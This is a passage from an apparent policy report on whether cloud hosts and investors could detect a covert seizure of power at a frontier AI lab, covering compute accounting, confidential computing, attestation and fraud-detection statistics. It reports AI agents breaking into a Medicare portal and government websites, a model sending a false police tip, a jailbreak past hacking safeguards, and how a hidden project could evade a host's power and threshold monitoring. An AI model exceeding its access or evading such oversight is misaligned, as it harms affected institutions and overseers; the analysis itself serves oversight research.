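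California came closer to regulating hosts of domestic labs. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train the most powerful models, but the governor vetoed it. The state's 2025 law, SB 53, requires large developers to send officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are relevant to a covert seizure, but the lab writes them, and hosts have no similar duty.

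The EU's AI Act also puts the duty on developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission. A separate EU directive requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, data traffic, stored data and temperatures. These figures cover a whole site over a year and were meant to help the EU save energy. No general rule in the EU or the United States requires a host to report that a domestic lab has used its chips in an unexpected way.

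### A worked example: 11,000 chips for 30 days

Suppose a lab rents a site the size of Colossus 1, with 220,000 chips drawing 300 megawatts, and a few executives give 5% of the chips to a hidden project. Each of those 11,000 chips can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the project achieves 40% of that speed, a realistic figure for training. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the project performs:

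11,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

If all of this goes into training one model, a twentieth of one site is enough to cross the EU's threshold for presuming a systemic risk on the 27th day. Reaching the 10²⁶ operations that the US order used would take almost nine months.

The host could not find the project by watching for 10²⁵ operations, because the whole site does that many about every 32 hours, or about 2.3 × 10²⁶ over 30 days. The host's estimate of the lab's total computing would be well above both thresholds in any normal month, with or without the hidden project.

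As in the earlier spending example, the bill would stay the same because the lab has already rented the chips. This is true whether the lab pays a fixed fee or by the hour.

The total power might hardly change either. The project's share is 15 megawatts, but the chips would have used most of that serving customers anyway. In tests by Luo and colleagues, the server drew an average of 1,375 watts at its highest serving load and 1,406 watts when running an agent, a difference of about 2%. If 11,000 chips made the same switch, the site's power would rise by about 0.3 megawatts, or roughly 0.1%. Weather could have a larger effect by changing the cooling load.

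If the chips had been idle, the increase would be easier to see. On the same server, each chip drew about 325 watts more when generating text than when waiting. For 11,000 chips, that comes to about 3.6 megawatts, or 1.2% of the site's total. A host might notice that increase if power use was otherwise steady, but would probably conclude that the lab had found a use for its spare capacity.

More precise accounting would not solve the problem. The energy needed for a calculation varies with the kind of numbers involved and the state of the chip, so the same total energy use can reflect very different amounts of work. Using measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that energy use alone could not rule out undeclared work equal to at least 41% of the machine's declared capacity. The project in the example is far smaller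 than that, with only 5% of the chips.

The project could also run agents without training anything, so thresholds for training would not apply to it, however long it ran. Luo and colleagues' two-chip server handled about 20 requests at once, so 11,000 chips of the same kind could run about 110,000 agents at once. A frontier model is much larger than theirs and would need more chips for each agent, but even a tenth as many agents would be a large workforce.

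A host with detailed telemetry could still find the project if it checked the right records. Traffic to customers might fall by up to 5%. If the project was a training run, the switch records would show 11,000 chips exchanging data mostly with one another for a month, and storage would grow each time the run saved its progress. A host that tracked groups of chips might notice the change on the first day, long before it appeared in the accounts that shareholders see.

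From its measurements, the host would know roughly how large the job was, when it started, and perhaps that it was a training run. The measurements would be the same if the lab were preparing its next product. They wouldn't show who requested the job, whether the board knows about it, or whom the finished model will serve. To find out, the host would have to ask the lab.

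## What tenant isolation and confidential computing hide

Tenant isolation exists largely to keep a cloud host from looking inside the jobs a lab runs on its machines. It separates each customer's data and programs from other customers and from the host's staff. Confidential computing goes further, using hardware that shields data even while a chip is processing it. Tenant isolation is standard, but frontier labs have only begun to test confidential computing with customers.

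### Ordinary isolation

A cloud host usually divides each server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. A program called the hypervisor creates them, allocates memory and processor time to each, and keeps customers' programs separate from one another, but it does not necessarily keep the host out. *Security Model*, a guide from the AI developer Cohere, describes the server provider as a highly privileged party that can read anything in the servers' memory unless confidential computing prevents it.

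Amazon Web Services (AWS) has removed its own staff's access to customer data on its servers. Its Nitro System, launched in 2017, combines special-purpose hardware with a minimal hypervisor. According to AWS, nobody can log in to a Nitro server, read the memory of a customer's virtual machine or open the customer's encrypted storage. Staff maintain the servers through a small set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. As a result, AWS engineers cannot always diagnose a subtle fault where it occurs and may have to reproduce it with the customer on separate test equipment. AWSInsider (2024) reports that the same design covers machines with Nvidia chips and with AWS's own AI chips, Trainium and Inferentia.

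In late 2022, AWS hired the security firm NCC Group to examine the design. Redford (2023), in *Public Report*, describes an architecture review focused on specific security claims AWS had made, and AWS (2026) reports that NCC Group affirmed all of them. The review is good evidence about the design but weaker evidence about any particular server today, because it concerned the architecture and is more than three years old.

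Customers still have to trust AWS, which designs the Nitro hardware and could in principle change it. AWS has therefore written the limits on staff access into its service terms. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI also forbids CoreWeave to look at OpenAI's data unless the law requires it. A host may keep to such limits even when it investigates a customer, as Microsoft did when it reviewed the Israeli military's use of its cloud without reading the military's data.

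A lab can also encrypt its stored files with keys that it controls, so the host cannot read the models and training data it stores. But a chip normally needs readable data, so the lab's software has to decrypt the files first. Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that encryption on disk and on the network has protected business data for years, but a prompt sits in memory as plain text once a model starts to process it. Confidential computing is designed to protect data in memory during processing.

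### How confidential computing works

Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, and Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explain the main steps. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is the protected area that the hardware creates.)

1. **The processor shields the memory.** The lab's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, a feature that Intel and AMD build into their server processors. The processor encrypts what the machine keeps in memory, using keys that the hypervisor never holds. The hypervisor still decides how much memory the machine gets, but would find only scrambled data there.
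2. **The AI chip joins the protected area.** Large models run mostly on AI chips, which have their own memory. The AI chip starts in a protected mode and sets up an encrypted link with the main processor. On recent Nvidia systems, the links between AI chips in the same server are encrypted too.
3. **The hardware attests to its software.** As the machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software, which changes if anyone alters the code. It signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to a secret built into the chip. This signed statement is an attestation. Someone outside can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compare the fingerprint with that of approved software.
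4. **The lab releases the keys.** The model's weights arrive encrypted. The lab's key server sends the decryption key only if the attestation matches, through a channel that ends inside the protected machine. If someone has changed the software, the weights stay locked.

Confidential computing lets the host run a machine without being able to read its contents. The host can still see when the machine is busy and how much data goes in and out. Attacks that require physical access to the hardware have broken some of these protections.

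The lab also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, because anyone who controlled the manufacturer's signing keys could produce false attestations. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on LessWrong, says users must also trust network operators and abuse-monitoring systems. If a lab rents Google's own AI chips, Google is both the manufacturer and the host, so the protection depends partly on the company it is supposed to keep out.

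### Supported chips and the cost in speed

Nvidia's H100 supports confidential computing, as do the newer B200 and B300. The largest models need several chips at once, but early versions of the technology could protect only one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) still called this the central limitation in April. By June, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, had run models across eight B200 chips in one protected machine. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, and they tested its speed but not its security.

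One test compared the same B200 server with confidential computing on and off. Turning it on slowed model serving by 1–3% with well-configured software, but could slow it by 30–40% with standard software. NVIDIA measured losses of 1–7.5% on the B300. Results for the older H100 vary more. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports a loss of 4–8%, while *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports 17.7% for one model and 21.1% for another. Software may explain part of the difference, given how much it mattered on the B200.

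Confidential computing slows training because the hardware has to encrypt every exchange of results between chips. In most of Asad and Grunseid's eight-chip tests, training steps took 11–13% longer, but with one lower-precision number format they took 24% longer. A frontier training run connects thousands of servers. Confidential mode currently blocks direct transfers between AI chips in different servers, so the data has to go through the main processors. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows training. They describe a new hardware standard that could allow direct transfers, but it was not yet available on their system.

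For the lab in the earlier example, which spends $1.25 billion a month on computing, a 3% slowdown would cost about $37.5 million a month. If the lab spent all of it on training, a 13% increase in chip time would cost about $162.5 million a month, before counting the unmeasured cost of linking servers. A lab might accept the smaller cost for security but refuse the larger one, which would also delay its next model.

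No lab is publicly known to train a frontier model with confidential computing, though several companies use it to serve models. Apple, Google and Meta already run such systems, according to the LessWrong post, and Cohere began selling one in September 2026. That month, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented confidential computing for serving models. On 25 November, OpenAI announced that it was testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes the system as keeping prompts and answers encrypted while specially isolated hardware processes them. OpenAI is adding capacity for a wider release but has given no date.

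OpenAI designed the service to hide customers' data from its own staff. A lab could use the same kind of hardware to hide its internal deployment from a cloud host, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced that it does.

### What stays visible under each arrangement

The table assumes that the lab rents virtual machines from the host. The last column also assumes that the lab agrees to send the host its attestations.

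| Information | Ordinary virtual machine | No staff access, as with Nitro | Confidential computing | Confidential computing with shared attestations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Chip-hours, storage and traffic | The same | The same | The same, and the host can compare it with the jobs the lab declares |
| Timing | When machines start, stop and get busy | The same | The same, but with fewer detailed chip readings | As for confidential computing |
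| Power | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Destination | Network addresses the machines contact | The same | The same | The same |
| Content | Technically readable, but contracts usually forbid it | Hidden from staff by design | Hidden by hardware | Hidden by hardware |
| Model identity | Technically readable | Only what the lab tells the host | Only what the lab tells the host | A fingerprint of the software, and of the model if the software checks it |

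Customer-held keys change only the content row, and only for stored files.

Power readings remain useful because encryption hides the data but not the power used to process it. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode did not increase power draw, and sometimes lowered it slightly because the chips spent more time waiting. A host could therefore still use a power meter to look for training. However, Nvidia's confidential mode disables detailed profiling and some timing functions, which might otherwise leak protected data. A classifier that relies on readings from inside the chip, such as Rahman and Tajdari's, might therefore have less data to use.

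A host that has already shut its own staff out of customers' memory loses little more visibility when a lab adopts confidential computing. The change matters more to a host that could still read that memory in an emergency, for example under a court order. With confidential computing, the court would have to order the lab to hand over the information, and the lab's leaders would know about the investigation.

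### Security and oversight

Labs have strong reasons to want this protection. Anyone who stole a powerful model's weights could run the model without the lab's safety limits and misuse it. A report from the research organisation RAND defines five levels of security for weights. The top two aim to stop attackers as capable as a national intelligence service. For these levels, the report strongly recommends confidential computing where available, according to Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

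Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, worked with Anthropic on a design for confidential inference systems. Their paper, *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), covers design principles and security risks, but it is not evidence that Anthropic has built such a system.

Many of the labs' customers also want secrecy. Hospitals, banks, law firms and government agencies often cannot send sensitive records to a company whose staff might read them. A host that read everything would expose all these customers to spying and leaks in the hope of catching something that may never happen.

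But a host that cannot read its customers' content cannot check it for misuse. Labs face the same problem with their own customers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that in August 2026, Anthropic required business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to let it keep their data for 30 days, while OpenAI was testing a way to avoid keeping customer data.

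OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) accepts that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. In OpenAI's Private Safety Processing system, software looks for patterns in related requests, and OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. The customer gets the full alert and can share more, for instance to appeal a decision. Anthropic announced something similar in September. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a service that stores data in customers' own cloud accounts under their own keys and sends alerts directly to the customers.

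A host could in principle ask for alerts of this kind about a lab's internal models. The lab would be the customer, so it would hold the keys, receive the full alert and decide what to share. That would work reasonably well if a junior employee were misusing a model and the lab's leaders wanted to stop it. If the leaders were responsible for the misuse, the host might never learn more than a category and a severity level.

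Isolation can also reduce what a lab's own employees see. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* describes machines that customers can configure to shut out their own staff. This is a sensible defence against an employee who wants to steal a model, but it could also leave fewer employees able to check what a sensitive project is doing. A lab that uses such machines would need some other check on the people who approve the software.

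### What a lab could prove without revealing content

Some engineers think privacy and oversight need not conflict. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that encryption and attestation can support strong safety checks without routine human access. Tetali also lists difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates. If a lab and its cloud host applied this idea, the lab would prove a few facts about its jobs to the host while keeping prompts, answers and weights secret.

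The simplest useful fact to verify is which model is running. *Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) proposes running safety tests inside protected hardware, so that users can later verify that they are dealing with the model that passed, without the developer revealing the weights. At a frontier lab, this could address a weakness in outside evaluation by showing that the model an evaluator tested is the one the lab uses internally.

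*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* describes a November 2026 prototype that ties an attestation to a particular model. The attested software contains the expected fingerprints of the model's files and checks them before loading the model. The prototype can also report suspected misuse to the provider, but it shows each report to the user before sending it. In the test, the text declared to the user exactly matched what the provider received. Declaring reports in advance protects users from secret surveillance, but in a covert seizure it would warn the suspects before anyone else.

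Attestation could also cover monitoring software. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that chips issue signed receipts for their work, which could show that specific safeguards or automated oversight were in place. If a host received these receipts for all of a lab's internal agents, it could notice when thousands of chips began running without the usual monitor. This would be a much more precise warning than a change in power use or network traffic.

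*KNOX* (2026) describes a research system that attests to each step of a run. The system derives a policy from the user's request, the available tools and the applicable regulations, then signs fingerprints of the policy and those inputs so that nobody can later substitute a more permissive policy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes a more ambitious proposal, in which chips would certify which code and data produced a model, or which model produced a piece of text. It acknowledges that disguised weights and data could be hard to identify.

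Most of this is not ready for use between a lab and a host. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari estimates that attested serving is two to three years from general use, since the hardware exists and companies mainly need to build it into their products. OpenAI's test suggests that this work has begun. Certificates for each answer may need another five to ten years of research. Ansari also warns that the available mechanisms work best when the company running the model cooperates, and that none is adequate against an operator with a state's resources. No lab is publicly known to send its hosts attested records of internal deployment.

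### The chips nobody attests to

A valid attestation covers one protected machine and reveals nothing about the machine next to it. Gloria Z calls this gap between a single machine and a whole data center the "gaping hole" in using confidential computing for governance. Proving that a lab is not running a particular kind of project would require an account of everything its chips did, with a total that matches their full capacity.

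A host can check that total, because it knows how many chips it has rented out. The site in the earlier example has 220,000 chips, which provide 158.4 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the lab sent attestations for every chip except the 11,000 in the hidden project, they would cover 150.5 million chip-hours. The host could see that 7.9 million chip-hours were unexplained, then use its power readings to check whether those chips had been working.

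Some of the gap would be normal, since chips fail, restart and sit idle. The lab might also leave a secret research project out of the scheme for commercial reasons. The host and the lab would need to agree beforehand how large a gap to tolerate and what the lab must explain. The host would also need the lab's other hosts to do the same accounting.

Even a complete record would contain many fingerprints the host wouldn't recognize, because a frontier lab changes its software constantly and a model's weights change with every training step. The host could compare fingerprints with a list of approved models and programs, but someone at the lab would have to write the list. An independent evaluator could approve the entries instead, if the lab gave it enough access to examine the code and test the models.

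The fingerprint would confirm that the weights had not changed since someone recorded them, so the attestation would be valid even if the model already had a secret loyalty at that point. If an evaluator later discovered the loyalty in a stored model, the host could search its records for that model's fingerprint and find out where and when it had run. This would help investigators trace the damage, but it would not shorten *D*, the time to the first well-founded suspicion.

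Attestation also cannot establish what a leader intends. It could prove that a monitoring program was running, but not that anyone independent read the alerts. A system like *KNOX* could show that an agent's authorised actions came from the user's request alone. If the user were an executive attempting a covert seizure, the record would show that the agent had stayed within the executive's instructions.

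## How partners have found out in past cases, and how long it took

Cloud hosts have sometimes learned what a customer was doing without reading its data, usually because someone told them. No partner has publicly reported a covert seizure, so the best evidence comes from other kinds of hidden activity. This section covers a military's use of a cloud, a weakness in a new model, suspected copying by a rival, AI agents that broke into websites, and corporate fraud.

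### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

In 2022 Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, began storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Arab News' *Israel’s Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (2025) puts the number at millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank. According to TRT World, the Guardian exposed the arrangement on 6 August 2025, using leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli military intelligence.

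Microsoft had already reviewed the military's use of its technology once, after earlier press reports worried employees and the public. It hired an outside firm to help, and the reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read internal documents. Microsoft (2025) announced in May that they had found no breach of its terms of service. It also acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the Israeli defence ministry did on other companies' clouds.

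The Guardian's allegations were more precise, and nine days after they appeared Microsoft opened a formal review under an outside law firm. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), a message to staff from Microsoft's president, explains that the reviewers used the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and emails. They did not look at the military's data. The records supported parts of the Guardian's story, such as the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. On 25 September, 50 days after the Guardian's report and about three years after the storage began, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI services.

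Microsoft presumably had the storage figures all along, since it charges customers for storage. But a growing storage bill normally means that business is going well, and the figures became evidence only after someone described what the files contained. Smith acknowledged that some of the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. Similarly, a host's records of a frontier lab probably wouldn't often give it a reason for suspicion, but they could help it check someone else's allegation.

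Some of Microsoft's own staff may have known much earlier. The company told the Guardian that it had "no information" about the kind of data the unit planned to store, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Media response*. But a Guardian passage quoted in Hasnain's *‘A million calls an hour’* reports that Microsoft engineers seem to have understood that the data would include audio files and other raw intelligence. Some employees in Israel, including former members of the unit, also appear to have known what the project was for. If so, individual employees had the information long before Microsoft acted on it, and the company acted only after a newspaper reported the story.

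The unit had reportedly moved the data by the time Microsoft cut off the services. GeekWire, citing the Guardian, reports that the transfer took place in early August and that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

### Amazon and Claude Fable 5

On 13 June 2026 The Information reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about Anthropic's models with US officials shortly before the government restricted them. A source told Reuters the same thing, according to Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), although Amazon would not discuss its conversations with governments. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that officials acted after learning of a report by Amazon's researchers.

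The researchers had been testing Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June with safeguards against its use for hacking. They found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got past those safeguards. Fable 5 then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Amazon promptly told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy then mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) makes the contact sound more deliberate, saying that Amazon called officials that night to share its report. At least five other companies also called.

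The next day the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The restrictions lasted until 30 June.

Amazon found the problem and told the government within two days of the model's release, much faster than anyone reacted in the Microsoft case. It found the jailbreak by testing a product that anyone could buy, so another customer with skilled researchers could have found it too. Amazon's stake in Anthropic and its data centers played no reported part. The finding concerned how outsiders might misuse Fable 5 and gave no information about who was using Anthropic's internal models, or for what.

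People also disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the problem as isolated. Other researchers could test Amazon's findings by repeating its requests to the model, but a partner that suspected a covert seizure would have no test that simple to offer.

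The episode gives some support to the deterrence argument's second premise, that partners would act on what they knew. Amazon gave officials information that badly hurt a company it had invested billions in, though it may not have expected such a strong reaction. It also told Anthropic first, as security researchers normally do when they find a flaw. If Amazon suspected a covert seizure, telling the lab first could warn the people responsible.

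### Microsoft and suspected copying through OpenAI's interface

In the autumn of 2024, security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's cloud host, saw people taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which developers pay for so they can build OpenAI's models into their own software. The researchers believed these people might be linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) reports that Microsoft notified OpenAI, and that the two companies were investigating together by late January 2025.

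The concern was distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek might have done this. Neither company has said when the activity began, so outsiders can't tell how long Microsoft took to notice it.

The case is encouraging for hosts, because Microsoft's researchers apparently noticed the activity without a tip from the press or OpenAI. But conditions were favourable. The suspects were outside customers, whose API use a provider can compare with that of thousands of others. Microsoft and OpenAI also both stood to lose if a competitor copied the models, so Microsoft could report its suspicion to OpenAI and expect help.

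People inside a lab would not need the public API, and they could ask for enormous amounts of output without standing out, because labs routinely generate data to train new models.

### How late labs learned what their own agents had done

Labs can read their own logs, which partners usually cannot. Even so, in several incidents in 2026, labs took weeks or months to notice what their AI agents had done on the open internet.

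In June, OpenAI was internally testing an agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages that the Australian government released. While researching medical spending, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

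| Event | Date in Australia | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 92 |
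| The prime minister tells the public | About 24 September | About 97 |

OpenAI found the June breach while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It began that review because of the Hugging Face break-in in July, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Without the July break-in, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find the June breach.

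OpenAI then chose to wait four weeks before telling the agency, because it wanted to finish investigating and give a detailed account. It emailed a public address for security tips, which the agency's staff checked once a day. Sam Altman had met Australia's acting prime minister earlier in September and, according to the minister, did not mention the breach, though Altman may not have known about it. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the intrusions and its response. It accepted that it should have notified the government sooner, as Smalley and Greig (2026) also report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*.

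OpenAI missed another set of intrusions altogether. Around the middle of the year, its agents accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the SEC. Görgen reports that researchers at Transluce discovered the intrusions and that OpenAI confirmed them in late September. Transluce was an outside lab and had not yet begun work as an embedded evaluator at OpenAI.

Görgen, citing the New York Times, writes that some OpenAI employees warned management months before the Hugging Face break-in that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during testing. Managers replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. A partner in contact with those employees could have learned of the weak monitoring before any of the incidents became public.

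In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police treated it as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called unacceptable.

No host has publicly said it noticed any of these intrusions. A host's network records might have shown a connection to a government website, but agents that do research routinely visit such sites.

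### Why partners hear later than the lab

A partner that relies on a lab's reports cannot suspect a problem until the lab has noticed and reported it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took at most 54 days to notice the problem and another 29 to report it, so the agency whose website the agent had broken into waited at most 83 days. OpenAI's investors and hosts had a weaker claim to a warning. Unless the company told them privately, they would have waited about 97 days for the prime minister's announcement.

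Reports can also be incomplete. According to Görgen, OpenAI published a list of incidents with its new reporting protocol days after notifying the Australian agency, but the list omitted the Medicare breach. A partner that relied on the list would have had no reason to ask about the breach.

In all of these cases, the lab's leaders had reasons to find out what had happened. If a lab's leaders were carrying out a covert seizure themselves, they would know about it from the start, so *L* would be zero. The partner's wait would then depend entirely on *R*, and the leaders, who would control the reports, would want *R* to be as long as possible. The partner would need a source that did not depend on them, such as an employee, a journalist or an outside researcher.

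### How long frauds last and who reports them

Corporate fraud provides far more cases, many involving senior insiders who hide what they are doing. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, surveys its members about frauds they have investigated. *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, in which people used their jobs to enrich themselves at their organisation's expense.

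The median fraud lasted 12 months before someone detected it. The more senior the person responsible, the longer it lasted.

| Type of fraud | Median time to detection |
|---|---|
| By an ordinary employee | 8 months |
| By a manager | 14 months |
| By an owner or executive | 23 months |
| False financial statements, whoever was responsible | 24 months |

ACFE found that frauds took a median of 12 months to come to light, whether they had one, two, or three or more perpetrators. A larger group has more people who could talk, but it may also be better at hiding what it does, which could cancel out the extra risk. The finding gives little support to the hope that a covert seizure would be discovered quickly just because several people had to take part.

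Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the study, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees provided 55% of the tips, so they helped to expose about 24% of all the frauds. Vendors provided 11% of the tips and helped to expose about 5% of the frauds. A cloud host is a vendor to the lab, so the 5% figure is probably the closest to how often a host's warning might expose misconduct. However, many vendors' tips may concern bribes or false invoices, which vendors see directly.

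Shareholders and owners provided only 1% of tips, or roughly ten of the 2,402 cases. They may have found other frauds by reading accounts or questioning managers. But the low figure is consistent with how little a frontier lab's accounts reveal about how it uses its models.

An earlier study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), reached a similar conclusion. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined frauds that came to light at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that employees, journalists and industry regulators played important parts in detection, which did not rely mainly on investors, auditors and the SEC.

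### Frauds that nobody catches

ACFE's figures cover only detected frauds. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many go undetected. It uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the largest US accounting firms and the auditor of the failed energy company Enron. All of Andersen's clients had to find new auditors in 2002, whether or not they had done anything wrong, and they came under unusually close scrutiny.

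If Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies beforehand, any extra frauds found among them would reflect the closer scrutiny. The economists compared the two groups and concluded that only about a third of frauds at large listed US companies normally come to light. The share would be even lower if the scrutiny missed some frauds at Andersen's former clients, because the calculation assumes it exposed them all.

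The 12-month median covers only frauds that were caught, and a third of those in ACFE's study came to light within six months. If only a third of all frauds are ever caught, then about 11% of all frauds (a third of a third) are caught within six months. This estimate is rough because the studies cover different kinds of fraud, and ACFE's cases come from organisations of every size around the world. It still suggests that a partner should not assume misconduct would come to light within half a year.

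### FTX's investors

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX raised nearly $2 billion from investors such as the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital and Singapore's state investment company, Temasek, but none of its outside investors had a board seat.

FTX co-founder Gary Wang testified at the 2023 fraud trial of his co-founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, that the company had changed its code in 2019. The change let Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned, withdraw more money than it had in its account. The money came from FTX's customers. Temasek spent about eight months examining FTX in 2021 and reviewed audited accounts that showed a profit, but did not discover the arrangement.

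On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published details of a leaked Alameda balance sheet. Customers began withdrawing their money from FTX, which could not pay them all and filed for bankruptcy nine days after the article. The investors had been exposed to the fraud for up to three years and learned of the problem at about the same time as the public.

An FTX director could have asked who was allowed to borrow customers' money, while an outside investor had no clear right to ask. But Bankman-Fried could have lied to a director too, and OpenAI's directors said before and after the 2023 board crisis that they had not received full information. Someone who could read FTX's code would have had a better chance of finding Alameda's special treatment.

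### Where the comparison with a seizure fails

An executive's fraud resembles a covert seizure in that the people responsible have authority over the staff who might question them and can influence what auditors and investors see. The business can also look healthy for years. The 23-month median for frauds by owners and executives is therefore a better starting point than the overall median of 12 months.

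But a fraud usually leaves something missing. FTX collapsed when customers asked for money it no longer had. Fraudsters also often have to create false records, which an investigator can compare with genuine ones. All but 11% of the frauds in ACFE's study involved an attempt at concealment. In the earlier example of a hidden project on 5% of a lab's chips, nothing is missing and the accounts might be accurate.

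Late detection is also less useful against a seizure than against a theft. A company that discovers a theft after two years can dismiss the thief, prevent further losses and perhaps recover some of the money, but a partner that discovers a seizure after it has succeeded may be unable to reverse it.

Other differences could make a seizure of power easier to detect than fraud. An employee who would ignore a colleague's false expenses might feel obliged to report an attempt to take over a government. A lab's computers also record far more of what people do than an ordinary company's paperwork does, and safety researchers already examine models for hidden behaviour. We can't measure these advantages from fraud statistics, because there is no set of past AI seizures of power to compare with the fraud cases.

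Much would depend on whether employees were willing and able to speak. In ACFE's study, organisations with formal channels for reporting fraud detected it after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without. Whistleblowers who didn't use a formal channel most often told their direct supervisor. At a lab, that supervisor might be involved or might report to someone who was.

A partner could offer the lab's staff a confidential way to contact it. Employees would still have confidentiality duties to the lab, and some might hesitate to speak to any outsider after OpenAI dismissed a researcher in a dispute over contact with METR. The channel would also become less useful as AI agents replaced the people who could use it.

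## Telling a seizure from ordinary secrecy

Most signs a partner might notice at a frontier lab also appear when nobody is planning a covert seizure. In 2026, labs held back strong models, restricted their own staff, moved resources from products to research, and guarded their secrets from companies close to their rivals. A sign is useful only if it is more likely during a seizure than in an ordinary year.

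### Ordinary secrecy in 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Many employees doubt that these models can be released safely, and people at both companies have debated deploying future frontier models only internally. Such a policy would give a lab exclusive access to dangerous capabilities even if its motive were safety, so a partner could not infer the motive from the policy.

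A lab may also withhold a model because a government asks it to. In June, after a request from the Trump administration, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to customers the US government had cleared (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

Staff can also lose access to a model for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company allowed only limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks, paused access when the model behaved in unwanted ways, and restored limited access after adding safeguards. A partner's engineer might have seen only that OpenAI staff could no longer use their most impressive model.

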